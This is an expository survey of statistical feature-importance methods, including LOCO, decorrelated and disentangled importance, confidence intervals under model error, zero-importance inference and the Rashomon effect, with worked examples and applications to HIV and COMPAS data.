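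The correction also does not work in general for nonlinear relationships. If Y = X₁² + noise, with the same two features as before, the LOCO importance of X₁ falls from 2 to 0.69 as r rises from 0 to 0.9, but the normalised value rises from 2 to 3.62, so the division overcorrects.

Decorrelated LOCO removes the effect completely. It is the redraw variance described above divided by the feature's variance. LOCO would equal that redraw variance if the feature were independent of the others. For X₁, decorrelated LOCO is 4 in the running example and 2 in the nonlinear one, at every r.

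Decorrelated importance, like permutation importance, requires predictions for combinations of feature values that hardly occur in the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a case in which the outcome was five times one feature plus noise, and another feature was close to three times the square of the first. The true decorrelated importance of the first feature was 25, but the estimates were much too small because the method relied on regions with almost no data.

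Even with plenty of data everywhere, the decorrelated estimate is more sensitive to errors in the model. If the fitted coefficient of X₁ is 1.8 instead of 2, the estimate is 3.24 instead of 4. A correction exists, but it requires estimating the features' probability densities and dividing by the joint density, which is close to zero for rare combinations of feature values. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the correction impractical.

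Their 2021 paper suggested ways to make the problem easier. One is to assume that the feature has a linear effect, while the other features may act in any way. The decorrelated importance before division is then the feature's squared coefficient times its variance. Another is to drop features whose correlation with the feature of interest exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, before computing ordinary LOCO. However, the linear assumption may be false, and they call the threshold rule "somewhat ad-hoc".

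If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the decorrelated value for X₁ is as ambiguous as permutation importance. It is 4, 9 or 0 depending on whether one uses 2X₁ + X₂, 3X₁ or 3X₂, which all predict equally well. Verdinelli and Wasserman think it reasonable to conclude that one cannot estimate the importance in such a case. They call removing the correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend normalised LOCO for general use.

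### Disentangled Feature Importance

Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI), which Du and colleagues first posted in 2025, has a different aim. It divides the predictive information that correlated features share among those features, instead of removing it or imagining that the features are independent. The method has three steps:

1. Transform the features X into the same number of independent variables Z. Du and colleagues use optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another at the lowest total cost of moving probability.
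2. Compute the LOCO importance of each Z variable. Since these variables are independent, correlation cannot distort the result.
3. Pass the importance of each Z variable back to the original features, weighted by the square of how strongly each feature changes with that variable.

For normal features and a linear oracle predictor, one choice of transformation gives a division of R² that the statistician Genizi published in 1993. In the running example with r = 0.9, it writes the features as

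X₁ = 0.85Z₁ + 0.53Z₂
X₂ = 0.53Z₁ + 0.85Z₂

The oracle prediction 2X₁ + X₂ then becomes 2.23Z₁ + 1.91Z₂, so the importances of Z₁ and Z₂ are 4.95 and 3.65. The squared weights are 0.72 and 0.28. The importance of X₁ is therefore 0.72 × 4.95 + 0.28 × 3.65, or about 4.6, and that of X₂ is about 4.0. They add up to 8.6, the variance of the oracle's prediction.

| Importance of X₁ and X₂ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
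|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 4 and 1 | 3 and 0.75 | 0.76 and 0.19 |
| Normalised or decorrelated LOCO | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| DFI, with the transformation above | 4 and 1 | 4.6 and 2.4 | 4.6 and 4.0 |

DFI needs no reduced models, which saves computation. It suits an analyst who wants to know which measurements carry a signal, such as which genes in a group that tends to be active together. But a feature can score high without being needed. If Y = X₁ + noise and the correlation r between X₁ and X₂ is 0.9, X₂ adds nothing to a model that has X₁, yet it receives about 0.4 of a total importance of 1.

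The scores also depend on the transformation. If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the formula from the running example gives each feature 4.5. Du and colleagues use a different transformation for the same case, with Z₁ as the shared feature and Z₂ as unrelated noise, and it gives each feature 9. They acknowledge that DFI is a family of measures and that an analyst has to choose a transformation to get a definite score. They also accept that LOCO is well suited to selecting features.

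### When a value near zero is correct

LOCO's small values are appropriate when the question is about prediction. Suppose that r is 0.9, that a clinic already measures X₂, and that measuring X₁ would be expensive. The best prediction from X₂ alone has a mean squared error of 1.76, and adding X₁ lowers it to 1. This reduction of 0.76 is the LOCO importance of X₁. The normalised value of 4 would overstate the benefit about fivefold.

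Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, make this reply in general terms. They argue that whether correlation distorts an importance depends on the purpose of the measure. In predicting house prices, floor area and the number of rooms provide largely the same information, and someone interested in each feature's unique contribution should want a measure that lowers the importance of both because of this overlap. The only requirement they propose for every measure is that a feature should have zero importance exactly when it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide.

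LOCO with squared loss meets this requirement under common assumptions, such as noise that is independent of the features, but it can fail otherwise. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are independent and Y is normal with mean X₁ and variance X₂, then X₂ affects the spread of Y but not its mean. The LOCO importance of X₂ is therefore zero, although X₂ carries information about Y that X₁ does not.

Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that zero is correct for a feature that can be dropped without loss, but they worry that readers will take zero to mean that the feature has no relationship with the outcome. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025), which studies how correlation changes LOCO and permutation importance, takes no position on which notion of importance is better. The choice depends on the purpose, but "distortion" is a poor name for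 a value that is correct under the measure's own definition.

An analyst who sees several small LOCO values may drop all of those features at once, which can raise the risk by much more than the values suggest. At r = 0.9, the LOCO importances of X₁ and X₂ add up to only 0.95, but removing both features raises the risk by 8.6. Once X₁ is gone, the importance of X₂ rises from 0.19 to 7.84, so the analyst should recompute the values after each removal. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest also computing LOCO for groups, starting with the feature of interest, adding the feature most correlated with it, and continuing until the group includes every feature. If the importance rises sharply when a highly correlated feature joins the group, the original low value may reflect shared information, although the added feature may also contribute information of its own.

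## Confidence intervals for population importance, 2020 to 2026

The LOCO intervals of Lei and colleagues cover the difference between two particular fitted models. An interval for population importance must also allow for the gap between those models and the oracle predictors. Williamson and colleagues (preprint 2020, journal version 2023) worked out when this gap is small enough to ignore. Under their conditions, an analyst can compute almost the same simple interval as Lei and colleagues and read it as an interval for population importance.

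### Importance as a loss of predictiveness

Their definition extends population LOCO to other measures of predictiveness, for which higher values are better. The importance of a feature, or of a group of features, is how much predictiveness the oracle loses without it. It cannot be negative, because the full oracle could always ignore the feature. The paper works through four measures:

| Measure | Meaning | Extra requirement of the theory |
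|---|---|---|
| R² | Share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain | None |
| Deviance | For yes/no outcomes, the relative gain in log-likelihood over a model with no features | Predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 |
| Accuracy | Share of yes/no outcomes that the model predicts correctly | Few cases have a true probability close to one half |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher prediction than a random "no" case | Few pairs of cases have nearly equal true probabilities |

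The extra requirements ensure that a small error in the model has only a very small effect on its predictiveness. For example, if many cases had a true probability close to one half, a slight error could flip many yes/no predictions.

### Three parts of the error

The analyst estimates the oracle's predictiveness by fitting a model and testing it. In terms of risk, where lower is better, write Rₙ(f) for the average loss of a model f on n test points. Williamson and colleagues split the error of this estimate into three parts:

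Rₙ(f) − R(f*) = [Rₙ(f*) − R(f*)] + [R(f) − R(f*)] + remainder

The first bracket is the test-set error that would remain even with the oracle predictor f*. The second is the excess risk of the fitted model. The remainder is the test-set error of the fitted model minus that of the oracle, and it is small when the two models make similar predictions.

In the running example with r = 0, the fitted model 1.8X₁ + 1.1X₂ has an excess risk of 0.05. The typical sizes of the three parts are:

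| Test points | Test-set error of the oracle | Excess risk | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

The same decomposition applies to the reduced model, and subtracting one decomposition from the other gives the error of the importance estimate. Williamson and colleagues look for conditions under which only the test-set error matters in large samples, whereas Paillard and colleagues keep the excess risks in the formula in a February 2026 theorem.

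### Why small model errors cost little

Excess risk is a smaller obstacle than the slow convergence of flexible models to the oracle suggests, because risk is lowest at the oracle and changes little near it. Under squared loss, predictions that differ from the oracle's by δ in root mean square have an excess risk of δ². A difference of 0.2 gives an excess risk of 0.04, and a difference of 0.1 gives 0.01.

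Test-set error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). The excess risk scales with δ², so it becomes negligible by comparison if δ shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). This is the theory's central condition, and both the full and the reduced model must meet it.

Suppose that δ equals n^(−1/3), which is fast enough. With 10,000 observations, the excess risk is 0.002 and the test-set error, n^(−1/2), is 0.01. With a million observations, they are 0.0001 and 0.001, so the excess risk falls from about a fifth of the test-set error to a tenth. If δ equals n^(−1/8) instead, the excess risk is 10 times the test-set error with 10,000 observations and 32 times with a million. At this slower rate, unless the excess risks of the two models happen to cancel, an interval that ignores them becomes less likely to contain the true value as the data grow, because it narrows faster than the bias shrinks.

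When the conditions hold and the feature has nonzero importance, the interval of Lei and colleagues, computed from squared instead of absolute errors, is also valid for the population LOCO importance. In the running example with r = 0, the loss differences for X₁ have a standard deviation of about 6.9, so with 1,000 test cases the 95% interval is about 4 ± 0.43. The estimator is also efficient, meaning that in large samples no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance unless the analyst assumes more about the data.

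The interval does not account for model error. Neither does a bootstrap version that Williamson and colleagues tried, which keeps the fitted models fixed. In their simulations, it gave similar coverage and slightly narrower intervals in small samples. Refitting the models on each resample is unnecessary if model error is negligible, but without refitting, the bootstrap cannot detect when model error is too large to ignore.

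### What cross-fitting removes

If an analyst fits and tests a model on the same data, the remainder includes the effect of overfitting. The remainder is still provably small if the learning algorithm produces only fairly simple functions, but random forests and boosted trees may not meet this condition.

Cross-fitting avoids this restriction and still uses every observation for testing:

1. Divide the data at random into K parts, such as five.
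2. Set one part aside and fit the full and reduced models on the others.
3. Compute the importance on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each part and average the K results.

Because each model is tested only on cases it was not trained on, the remainder is an average of independent terms with a small variance, as in the table above, and it shrinks as the model approaches the oracle. The analyst can therefore use a learning algorithm of any complexity.

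Cross-fitting does not remove excess risk. Each model still has to approach the oracle faster than n^(−1/4), and each trains on only part of the data. Even with cross-fitting, the interval above fails for features of zero importance.

### The Super Learner and the simulations

Williamson and colleagues often used a Super Learner, a weighted ensemble of different kinds of model, to get as close to the oracle as possible. It fits each candidate algorithm on part of the training data, records its predictions for the rest, and repeats this until every training case has a held-out prediction from every candidate. It then chooses non-negative weights that add up to one and minimize the loss of the combined held-out predictions. The final predictor applies these weights to the candidates' predictions. An importance estimate made this way compares two ensembles, one with the feature and one without.

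The simulations tested the intervals on yes/no outcomes. The features were independent and standard normal, and the probability of "yes" followed a probit model, an S-shaped function of 2.5X₁ + 3.5X₂. One setting had only these two features, and the other added two null features. Each setting had 1,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes from 100 to 4,000. The true importances of X₁ and X₂ were 0.136 and 0.236 for accuracy, and 0.105 and 0.221 for AUC.

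They compared four ways to fit the models: a probit regression, which had exactly the right form; a generalised additive model, which sums a smooth curve for each feature; a random forest; and a Super Learner that combined these three types with boosted trees. With cross-fitting, the coverage of the 95% intervals rose to about 95% for all four as the datasets grew. Without it, coverage was still good for the probit and additive models, but not for the forest or the Super Learner. The forest's intervals for AUC never reached 50% coverage without cross-fitting, and sometimes had almost none. A forest can nearly memorise its training data with or without a given feature, so its losses on that data are a poor measure of the feature's value.

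Williamson and colleagues used a modified test, described below, for the null features. With cross-fitting, the test wrongly declared a null feature important at about the intended rate. Without cross-fitting, this error rate was too high when importance was measured by accuracy. It was also far too high when they cross-fitted the forest's importance estimate but not its standard error.

These settings were easy because the outcome depended on a single weighted sum of two features and the Super Learner's candidates included the true model. Harder simulations used 50, 100 or 200 features, of which only X₁ and X₂ mattered, and a Super Learner that combined boosted trees, random forests and the lasso. With 500 observations, the importance estimates for the two relevant features had extra bias, which grew with the number of null features and lowered coverage. With 3,000 observations, the results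 were about as good as in the easier settings. Adding correlations of 0.7 and 0.2 between relevant and null features made little difference to statistical performance, although in small samples the estimates were better for groups of correlated features than for single features. The test's error rate remained controlled throughout.

The bias at 500 observations is consistent with excess risk that is not yet negligible. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that models approach the oracle more slowly when there are more features, unless the analyst can exploit structure in the problem.

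### The breakdown at zero importance

Statisticians call an observation's contribution to the error of an estimate, in large samples, its influence. Du and colleagues write out the influence for LOCO with squared loss. With f* and g* as the full and reduced oracle predictors, it is

2(Y − f*(X)) × (f*(X) − g*(X₋ⱼ)) + (f*(X) − g*(X₋ⱼ))² − LOCO importance

For a null feature, the oracles with and without it are the same function and the importance is zero, so the influence function is zero for every observation. The normal approximation applies to the average of the influence function's values. When these are all zero, the estimate consists only of the excess risks and remainders that were assumed to be negligible, and these have no standard distribution.

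Chen, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Zipper*, give a minimal example with no features at all. The question is whether the mean of Y is zero. The full model predicts the mean of the training data and the reduced model predicts zero, so the importance is the squared population mean. The estimate works out as

2 × (test mean) × (training mean) − (training mean)²

Suppose the population mean is 0, the variance is 1, and there are 100 training and 100 test cases. Both sample means are typically about 0.1 in size, so the estimate is a few hundredths at most. Its average is −0.01, which is exactly the negative of the full model's excess risk.

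In this example, one can work out the distribution of the estimate and build a valid test. With flexible models, this is not possible in general, because their errors shrink more slowly and depend on the algorithm. Williamson and colleagues warn that a test based on the ordinary standard error may reject far too often or almost never, depending on how the analyst fits the models.

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) shows that the influence function of conditional importance also vanishes for null features, and proposes a corrected variance and a Wilcoxon test. The Wilcoxon test would have exactly the intended error rate at any sample size if the analyst could redraw the feature from its true conditional distribution.

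Features with small but positive importance are also difficult, because their estimates behave partway between those of features with zero importance and those with clearly positive importance. According to Verdinelli and Wasserman, nobody yet knows how to construct an interval that has the right coverage at every level of importance and also narrows as fast as possible when importance is zero.

### Remedies and their cost in power

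Williamson and colleagues avoid the breakdown by testing the two models on different cases. They cross-fit as before, but estimate the full model's risk on half of the parts and the reduced model's risk on the other half. The two estimates then have independent test-set errors, which do not cancel in the subtraction, so the difference in risk is approximately normal even for a null feature. This works unless all the features together have no predictive value. The analyst can also test whether the importance exceeds a threshold of practical interest, since even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample.

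When both models are tested on the same cases, an unusually noisy outcome raises both losses by similar amounts, so it mostly cancels out of the difference. When they are tested on separate cases, this noise stays in the estimate. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not use all the information in the data, and call a more powerful test "an important unresolved need".

Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest keeping the same test cases for both models and extending the ordinary interval at each end by s_Y/√n, where s_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. For null features, the estimate's random variation shrinks faster than this extension, so coverage approaches 100% and the interval is wider than necessary. They describe this and the other remedies as ad hoc.

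Another drawback of the extension is that the conclusion can depend on the outcome's units. LOCO importance is in squared units of the outcome, while the extension is in plain units. Converting the outcome from metres to centimetres therefore multiplies the importance by 10,000 but the extension by only 100. Standardising the outcome first would avoid this. Their procedure also averages the squared gap between the two models, which is more sensitive to model error than the difference in risk.

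Chen, Jia and colleagues propose Zipper, a compromise between separate and shared test cases in which the two models' test sets partly overlap. The shared cases restore some of the cancellation, and the unshared ones keep the estimate approximately normal for null features. They prove that power usually rises with the overlap. With complete overlap, the estimate is no longer approximately normal for null features, and with nearly complete overlap, the remaining test-set error is so small that model error can dominate it.

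A calculation shows how much these choices matter. Take the running example with r = 0 and add a third independent feature with coefficient 0.22, which gives it a LOCO importance of 0.05. Suppose that the analyst has the oracle predictors, so that there is no model error, and wants an 80% chance of finding that the importance is above zero at the 2.5% level:

| Method | Observations needed |
|---|---|
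| Ordinary interval, which is not valid for null features | 640 |
| Zipper with 90% overlap | 1,600 |
| Ordinary interval extended by s_Y/√n | 5,600 |
| Separate test cases for the two models | 26,000 |

The ranking depends on the example, because the extension grows with the total variance of the outcome, while the penalty for using separate test cases depends on the noise the features cannot explain. However, protecting against false positives can require many times more data.

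Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, also test on separate cases and report a considerable loss of power. They want to select features while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of null features among those selected. In one simulation with 400 observations, a linear outcome and a target rate of 20%, a LOCO-based selection method found 38% of the relevant features when there were 50 features in total, and 1.2% when there were 250.

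They replaced LOCO with a measure that keeps the full model and sets the feature to a constant. With the same separate test cases, the results were 100% and 49%. But neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.6, which lowers population LOCO and leaves the other measure unchanged, so part of the difference comes from the quantity being estimated rather than from estimation error. Like permutation, setting a feature to a constant can create inputs unlike any in the data.

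### An application to HIV antibodies

Williamson and colleagues applied their method to VRC01, an antibody that neutralises many strains of HIV. Two trials were testing whether it prevents infection, and the researchers wanted to know which parts of the virus's outer protein might affect how well the antibody worked. They used laboratory data on 611 pseudoviruses made from infected people's blood samples, with about 800 features of the protein sequence in 13 groups. The outcome was whether a low concentration of the antibody neutralised the virus. For the related analysis described below, the Super Learner had 14 candidates, including boosted trees, random forests and penalised regressions with various settings.

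The main analysis measured how much each group of features adds to a model that has only the geographic region of the infected person, so it was not LOCO. Five groups stood out by both accuracy and AUC, including the sites where the virus binds to human CD4 cells and the sites where VRC01 binds to the virus. Those two groups had p-values for AUC below 0.00000001, while the threshold after correction for 13 tests was 0.0038.

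A supplementary analysis left out one group at a time, with a slightly different measure of resistance as the outcome. Only the VRC01 binding sites then passed the threshold, and only for AUC (p = 0.0006). Shared information among the groups probably explains part of why fewer groups passed. Low power may also have contributed, because the test used separate cases from a sample of only 611. The data do not show how much each contributed.

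### Is the rate condition realistic?

All these intervals for population importance assume that the models approach the oracle faster than n^(−1/4). How fast a model can do so depends on the number of features d and on how smooth the oracle is. If all one knows is that the oracle has m derivatives, the best error that any method can guarantee shrinks, as Verdinelli and Wasserman note, in proportion to

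n^(−m/(2m + d))

This is faster than n^(−1/4) only if m is greater than d/2. With 20 features, the oracle would need more than 10 derivatives. Leaving out constants, the rates give these errors for 20 features and 10,000 observations:

| Derivatives | Rate | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/22) | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 2 | n^(−1/12) | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 10 | n^(−1/4) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The squared error has to be small compared with n^(−1/2), which is 0.01 when n = 10,000. If the function being estimated has one derivative, bringing the error down to 0.1 would take about 10²² observations.

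These are worst-case rates, and real problems often have structure that makes them easier. If the oracle is a sum of smooth curves, one per feature, a method that exploits this can achieve the rate for d = 1. With two derivatives, that rate is n^(−2/5), which is fast enough. If only two of the 20 features matter and the algorithm finds them, the problem is close to one with two features. This explains why the simulations with 3,000 observations and 200 features went well.

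However, the reduced oracle may lack structure even when the full oracle has it. If the outcome depends only on X₁, the full oracle is a function of one feature. Without X₁, the best prediction uses what the other features reveal about X₁, and it can be a complicated function of all of them. This difficulty hardly arose in the simulations because most of the features were independent.

The condition is also stricter for some measures. For R², it concerns the typical error of the predictions, but for accuracy and AUC, Williamson and colleagues' proof requires the largest error over all inputs to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). In large samples, a Super Learner predicts about as well as the best weighted combination of its candidate models, but it won't approach the oracle fast enough if no such combination does.

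An analyst cannot check the condition from the data, because that would require knowing the oracle. If it fails, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest reading the result as a "variability interval", which covers the average of the estimate over repeated studies. That average includes any bias from excess risk, so the interval describes the learning procedure at that sample size, not the population value.

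Chen, Jia and colleagues later adopted this condition from Williamson and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues also adopted it for their new measure. To select among p features, Wen and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the error must shrink faster than (n log p)^(−1/4). With 400 observations and 250 features, the stricter version lowers the benchmark from 0.22 to 0.15.

Their results suggest that model error matters at realistic sample sizes. In a simulation with 600 observations, 100 features and a complicated nonlinear outcome, they compared boosted trees with an ensemble that combined boosted trees, random forests and the lasso. When the data had extreme values and the features within each block of five had a correlation parameter of 0.6, the method found 46% of the relevant features with boosted trees and 78% with the ensemble, at similar false discovery rates. The choice of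 learner would have made almost no difference if both had met the condition and the sample had been large enough for the theory to apply.

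## Models that predict equally well and disagree on importance, 2001 to 2023

Many models can predict almost as well as the oracle and still rank the features differently, so a model's small excess risk does not determine which features it relies on. Breiman described this problem in 2001 and named it the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

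### Two models with the same risk

Correlated features make the effect easy to produce. Take the running example, Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise, with r = 0.9, and compare the oracle predictor with two fitted models:

| Model | Risk | Permutation importance of X₁ | Permutation importance of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2X₁ + X₂ (oracle) | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2.7X₁ + 0.3X₂ | 1.098 | 14.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.3X₁ + 1.7X₂ | 1.098 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

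The two fitted models have the same risk, so no amount of test data would show that one predicts better, but X₁ is far more important than X₂ in one model and less important in the other. Each model's predictions differ from the oracle's by 0.7 × (X₁ − X₂). Because the two features usually have similar values, the mean square of this difference is only 0.098, compared with 0.98 if the features were uncorrelated.

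The importances follow from a formula that Fisher and colleagues derive for linear models. For a model b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, the permutation importance of X₁ is

2b₁ × [Cov(Y, X₁) − b₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂)]

which here equals 2b₁ × (2.9 − 0.9b₂). A model that moves weight from X₂ to X₁ therefore increases the importance of X₁ twice over, through a higher b₁ and a lower b₂.

Breiman proposed to solve this by combining many good models into an ensemble, which may predict better than any of its members. This works perfectly in this example because the average of the two fitted models is the oracle. Fisher and colleagues object that many different ensembles may also fit the data well, so the same problem may arise among ensembles. How serious this is depends on how much the ensembles differ.

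### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues prefer to report the whole range of importances among good models. The analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose risk is at most ε above that of the reference model. Model class reliance is the lowest and the highest permutation importance in this set. Fisher and colleagues compute this importance by dividing the loss after shuffling the feature by the ordinary loss, so a value of 1 means no reliance and a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. Model class reliance can also be defined using the difference between the two losses.

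For all linear models in the running example, with the oracle as the reference and ε = 0.1, the ranges of the differences are:

| Measure | r = 0 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance of X₁ | 6.7 to 9.3 | 3.5 to 14.3 |
| Permutation importance of X₂ | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.2 to 5.6 |
| Conditional importance of X₁ | 6.7 to 9.3 | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| Conditional importance of X₂ | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

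When r is 0, every good linear model relies more on X₁ than on X₂. When r is 0.9, the permutation ranges overlap but the conditional ranges do not. Every good model therefore still relies more on the information unique to X₁ than on the information unique to X₂, but the models differ in how they divide the weight for shared information between the two features. Fisher and colleagues propose a conditional version of their range for users who care only about a feature's unique information.

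A low upper end means that no good model in the class relies much on the feature, so a user can discard it with little loss of accuracy. A high lower end means that every good model relies heavily on it. If the range runs from no reliance to heavy reliance, some good models do without the feature and others depend on it. The range depends on the class and on ε, but not on the algorithm that an analyst uses to pick a model from the class.

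An analyst cannot check every model in a large class one by one. To find the lower end, Fisher and colleagues instead choose a weight γ and search for the model that minimises

γ × (ordinary loss) + (loss after shuffling)

Call the minimum m, and let T be the highest ordinary loss that a good model may have. Provided that m is not negative, every good model then satisfies

(loss after shuffling) / (ordinary loss) ≥ m/T − γ

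A binary search finds the γ that makes this bound as tight as possible. For many classes of model, each step is no harder than ordinary training on a larger, reweighted data set. The upper end is harder to compute because the search has to favor models with a high loss after shuffling. Fisher and colleagues solved both problems for linear models and for kernel regression, which predicts from a case's similarity to reference cases. They left the computation for neural networks as an open problem.

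They applied the method to COMPAS, the proprietary reoffending score, using records of 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they studied kernel regressions that predict its score for violent reoffending, with a tolerance of about 10% of the loss:

| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
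| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good models ignore race and sex, and shuffling these variables raises the loss by no more than 56% in any good model. This upper limit cannot be found from the reference model alone. However, the conclusion applies to COMPAS only if at least one good kernel regression relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them. Nobody can check this without access to COMPAS.

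### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

The range of a feature's importance across good models can change from one bootstrap sample to another. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from one simulated data set of 124 observations and found every good decision tree for each sample. The number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good trees did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would suggest that every good tree relies on it.

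Their method, RID, therefore covers two sources of disagreement: the choice among good models and the chance composition of the data. It has five steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the data.
2. Find every model in the class whose loss on that sample is within ε of the lowest.
3. Compute the feature's importance for each of these models. The user can choose almost any importance measure.
4. For each value k, record the share of these models whose importance is at most k.
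5. Repeat for many bootstrap samples and average the shares.

RID outputs a full distribution of importance, from which the analyst can read off a mean or an interval. Each bootstrap sample counts equally, however many good models it has. Suppose one sample has 10 good models, 9 of which give the variable an importance above 0.1, and another has 10,000, of which 2,000 do. RID averages the two shares, 90% and 20%, to get 55%. Pooling all the models would give about 20%.

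Donnelly and colleagues prove that with 471 bootstrap samples, each estimated share is within 0.075 of its limiting value with 99% probability. This bound covers only the error from using finitely many bootstrap samples. They connect the result to the true data-generating function by assuming that models with losses similar to that function's also have similar importances. The assumption fails for permutation importance when two features are exact copies, because models can then have identical losses and very different importances.

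Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four simulated problems with known answers. It separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, but so did four simpler methods. In a harder test, they checked whether intervals from one training set contained each feature's importance to the true function, recomputed on 500 new data sets. RID's intervals did so 95% of the time, while each competing method almost always missed for at least one feature. They also compared intervals from 50 independent data sets, measuring similarity as the length of two intervals' overlap divided by the total length they cover. On the noisy problems, the median similarity was 0.69 for RID and below 0.55 for model class reliance and for another method that uses only one data set's good models.

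Donnelly and colleagues used 14,614 HIV-infected cells from two donors and 100 genetic features to predict whether a cell had a high viral load. The gene LINC00486, which earlier HIV research had not examined, ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of the distribution. Model class reliance was inconclusive for this gene because its range included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples. The other 21.6% of the distribution consists of good models for which the gene had no positive importance, so the paper overstates the result when it presents it as strong evidence that good models need LINC00486. The result is a reason to study the gene further, which is mainly how Donnelly and colleagues use it.

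RID requires a complete list or exact description of the good models. In 2023, one could be obtained only for decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models such as logistic regression. Analysts who use random forests, boosted trees or neural networks need another approach.

### Averaging over refits

An alternative is to train the same algorithm several times and average the importances. This works with any algorithm but covers only the models that the algorithm tends to produce, not every good model. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) defines the "learner-PFI" as a feature's expected importance over all the models that an algorithm could produce from fresh training data. To estimate it, the analyst repeatedly draws a training set from the data, fits a model and computes the feature's importance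 on the remaining rows, then averages the results.

The refits share data, so their importances vary less than those of independent studies would, and the usual standard error is too small. With m refits, Molnar and colleagues estimate the variance of the average as

(1/m + n_test/n_train) × (sample variance of the m importances)

The second term in the first bracket is a correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed for estimates of prediction error. With 15 refits and 63.2% of the rows used for training, the correction makes the interval about three times as wide.

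In simulations with a linear outcome and 1,000 observations, nominal 95% intervals from bootstrap refits of a random forest contained the learner-PFI 42% of the time without the correction and 90% with it. For linear models, the figures were 25% and 68%. When every refit used new data, coverage was about 95%. Adding more refits on the same data eventually lowers coverage, because the interval keeps narrowing although the data contain no more information. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits.

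Refitting also changed the ranking in their example, a random forest that predicts heart disease from the records of 918 patients. Cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram ranked high in a single forest. In the average over 15 refits, sex and an electrocardiogram change during exercise ranked above both. Only the slope of one electrocardiogram segment and the type of chest pain had intervals that excluded zero.

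These intervals are for the learner-PFI, which can differ from the population importance. Molnar and colleagues prove that the two are equal for conditional importance if the loss is squared error and the algorithm's predictions are correct on average. For ordinary permutation importance, the two can differ even under these conditions. Suppose that in the running example, with r = 0.9, an algorithm produces 2.7X₁ + 0.3X₂ half the time and 1.3X₁ + 1.7X₂ the other half. Its average prediction equals the oracle's. The conditional importances average 1.52 and 0.38, which match the population values, but the permutation importances average 8.9 and 2.9 instead of 8 and 2.

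*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) applies the same distinction between a fixed model and a learning algorithm to an importance score based on Shapley values.

### Gradients from different random seeds

Neural networks can disagree even when they have the same training data. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove an extreme version of this for yes/no classifiers. Given one classifier, there is another that predicts the same label for every input but has almost any chosen gradients, except close to the boundary between "yes" and "no". They start with any bounded function that has the desired gradients and shift it by constants, which does not change its gradients. The shifts are large enough to make the function positive wherever the original classifier predicts "yes" and negative wherever it predicts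 "no".

The proof concerns labels only, and the second classifier may give very different probabilities. It also does not say whether ordinary training produces such pairs. Black and colleagues therefore trained 500 networks with different random seeds on each of five tabular data sets. They drew 24 networks at a time and compared the gradients of every pair at the same test points:

| Data set | Average share of the top five features in common | Average rank correlation |
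|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 12% | 0.32 |
| German Credit | 27% | 0.25 |
| Warfarin | 67% | 0.72 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 0.75 |
| Adult | 83% | 0.83 |

On German Credit, two networks shared little more than one of their top five features for the same applicant. This overlap was not much higher than the 20% for two different applicants in a single network. Some features had opposite signs, counting towards a prediction in one network and against it in another. German Credit was the smallest of these data sets, with 800 observations, and its networks also often made different predictions. The other results show that the problem can be much milder.

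Black and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, whose seed-to-seed variation could be smaller or larger.

Black and colleagues also averaged the gradients within each ensemble and compared the results across ensembles. Agreement between ensembles rose with the number of members and roughly doubled on average across their main measures. Different ensembles can still disagree, but less than single networks do, which partly answers Fisher and colleagues' objection to Breiman's remedy.

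### Why a stable average can be wrong

Repeated estimates can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same interval would score a perfect 1 on the similarity measure that Donnelly and colleagues used. More realistically, a penalised regression shrinks coefficients towards zero. If r is 0 and its coefficient for X₁ varies between 1.7 and 1.9 across fits, averaging many fits gives a stable permutation importance of about 7.2 instead of 8.

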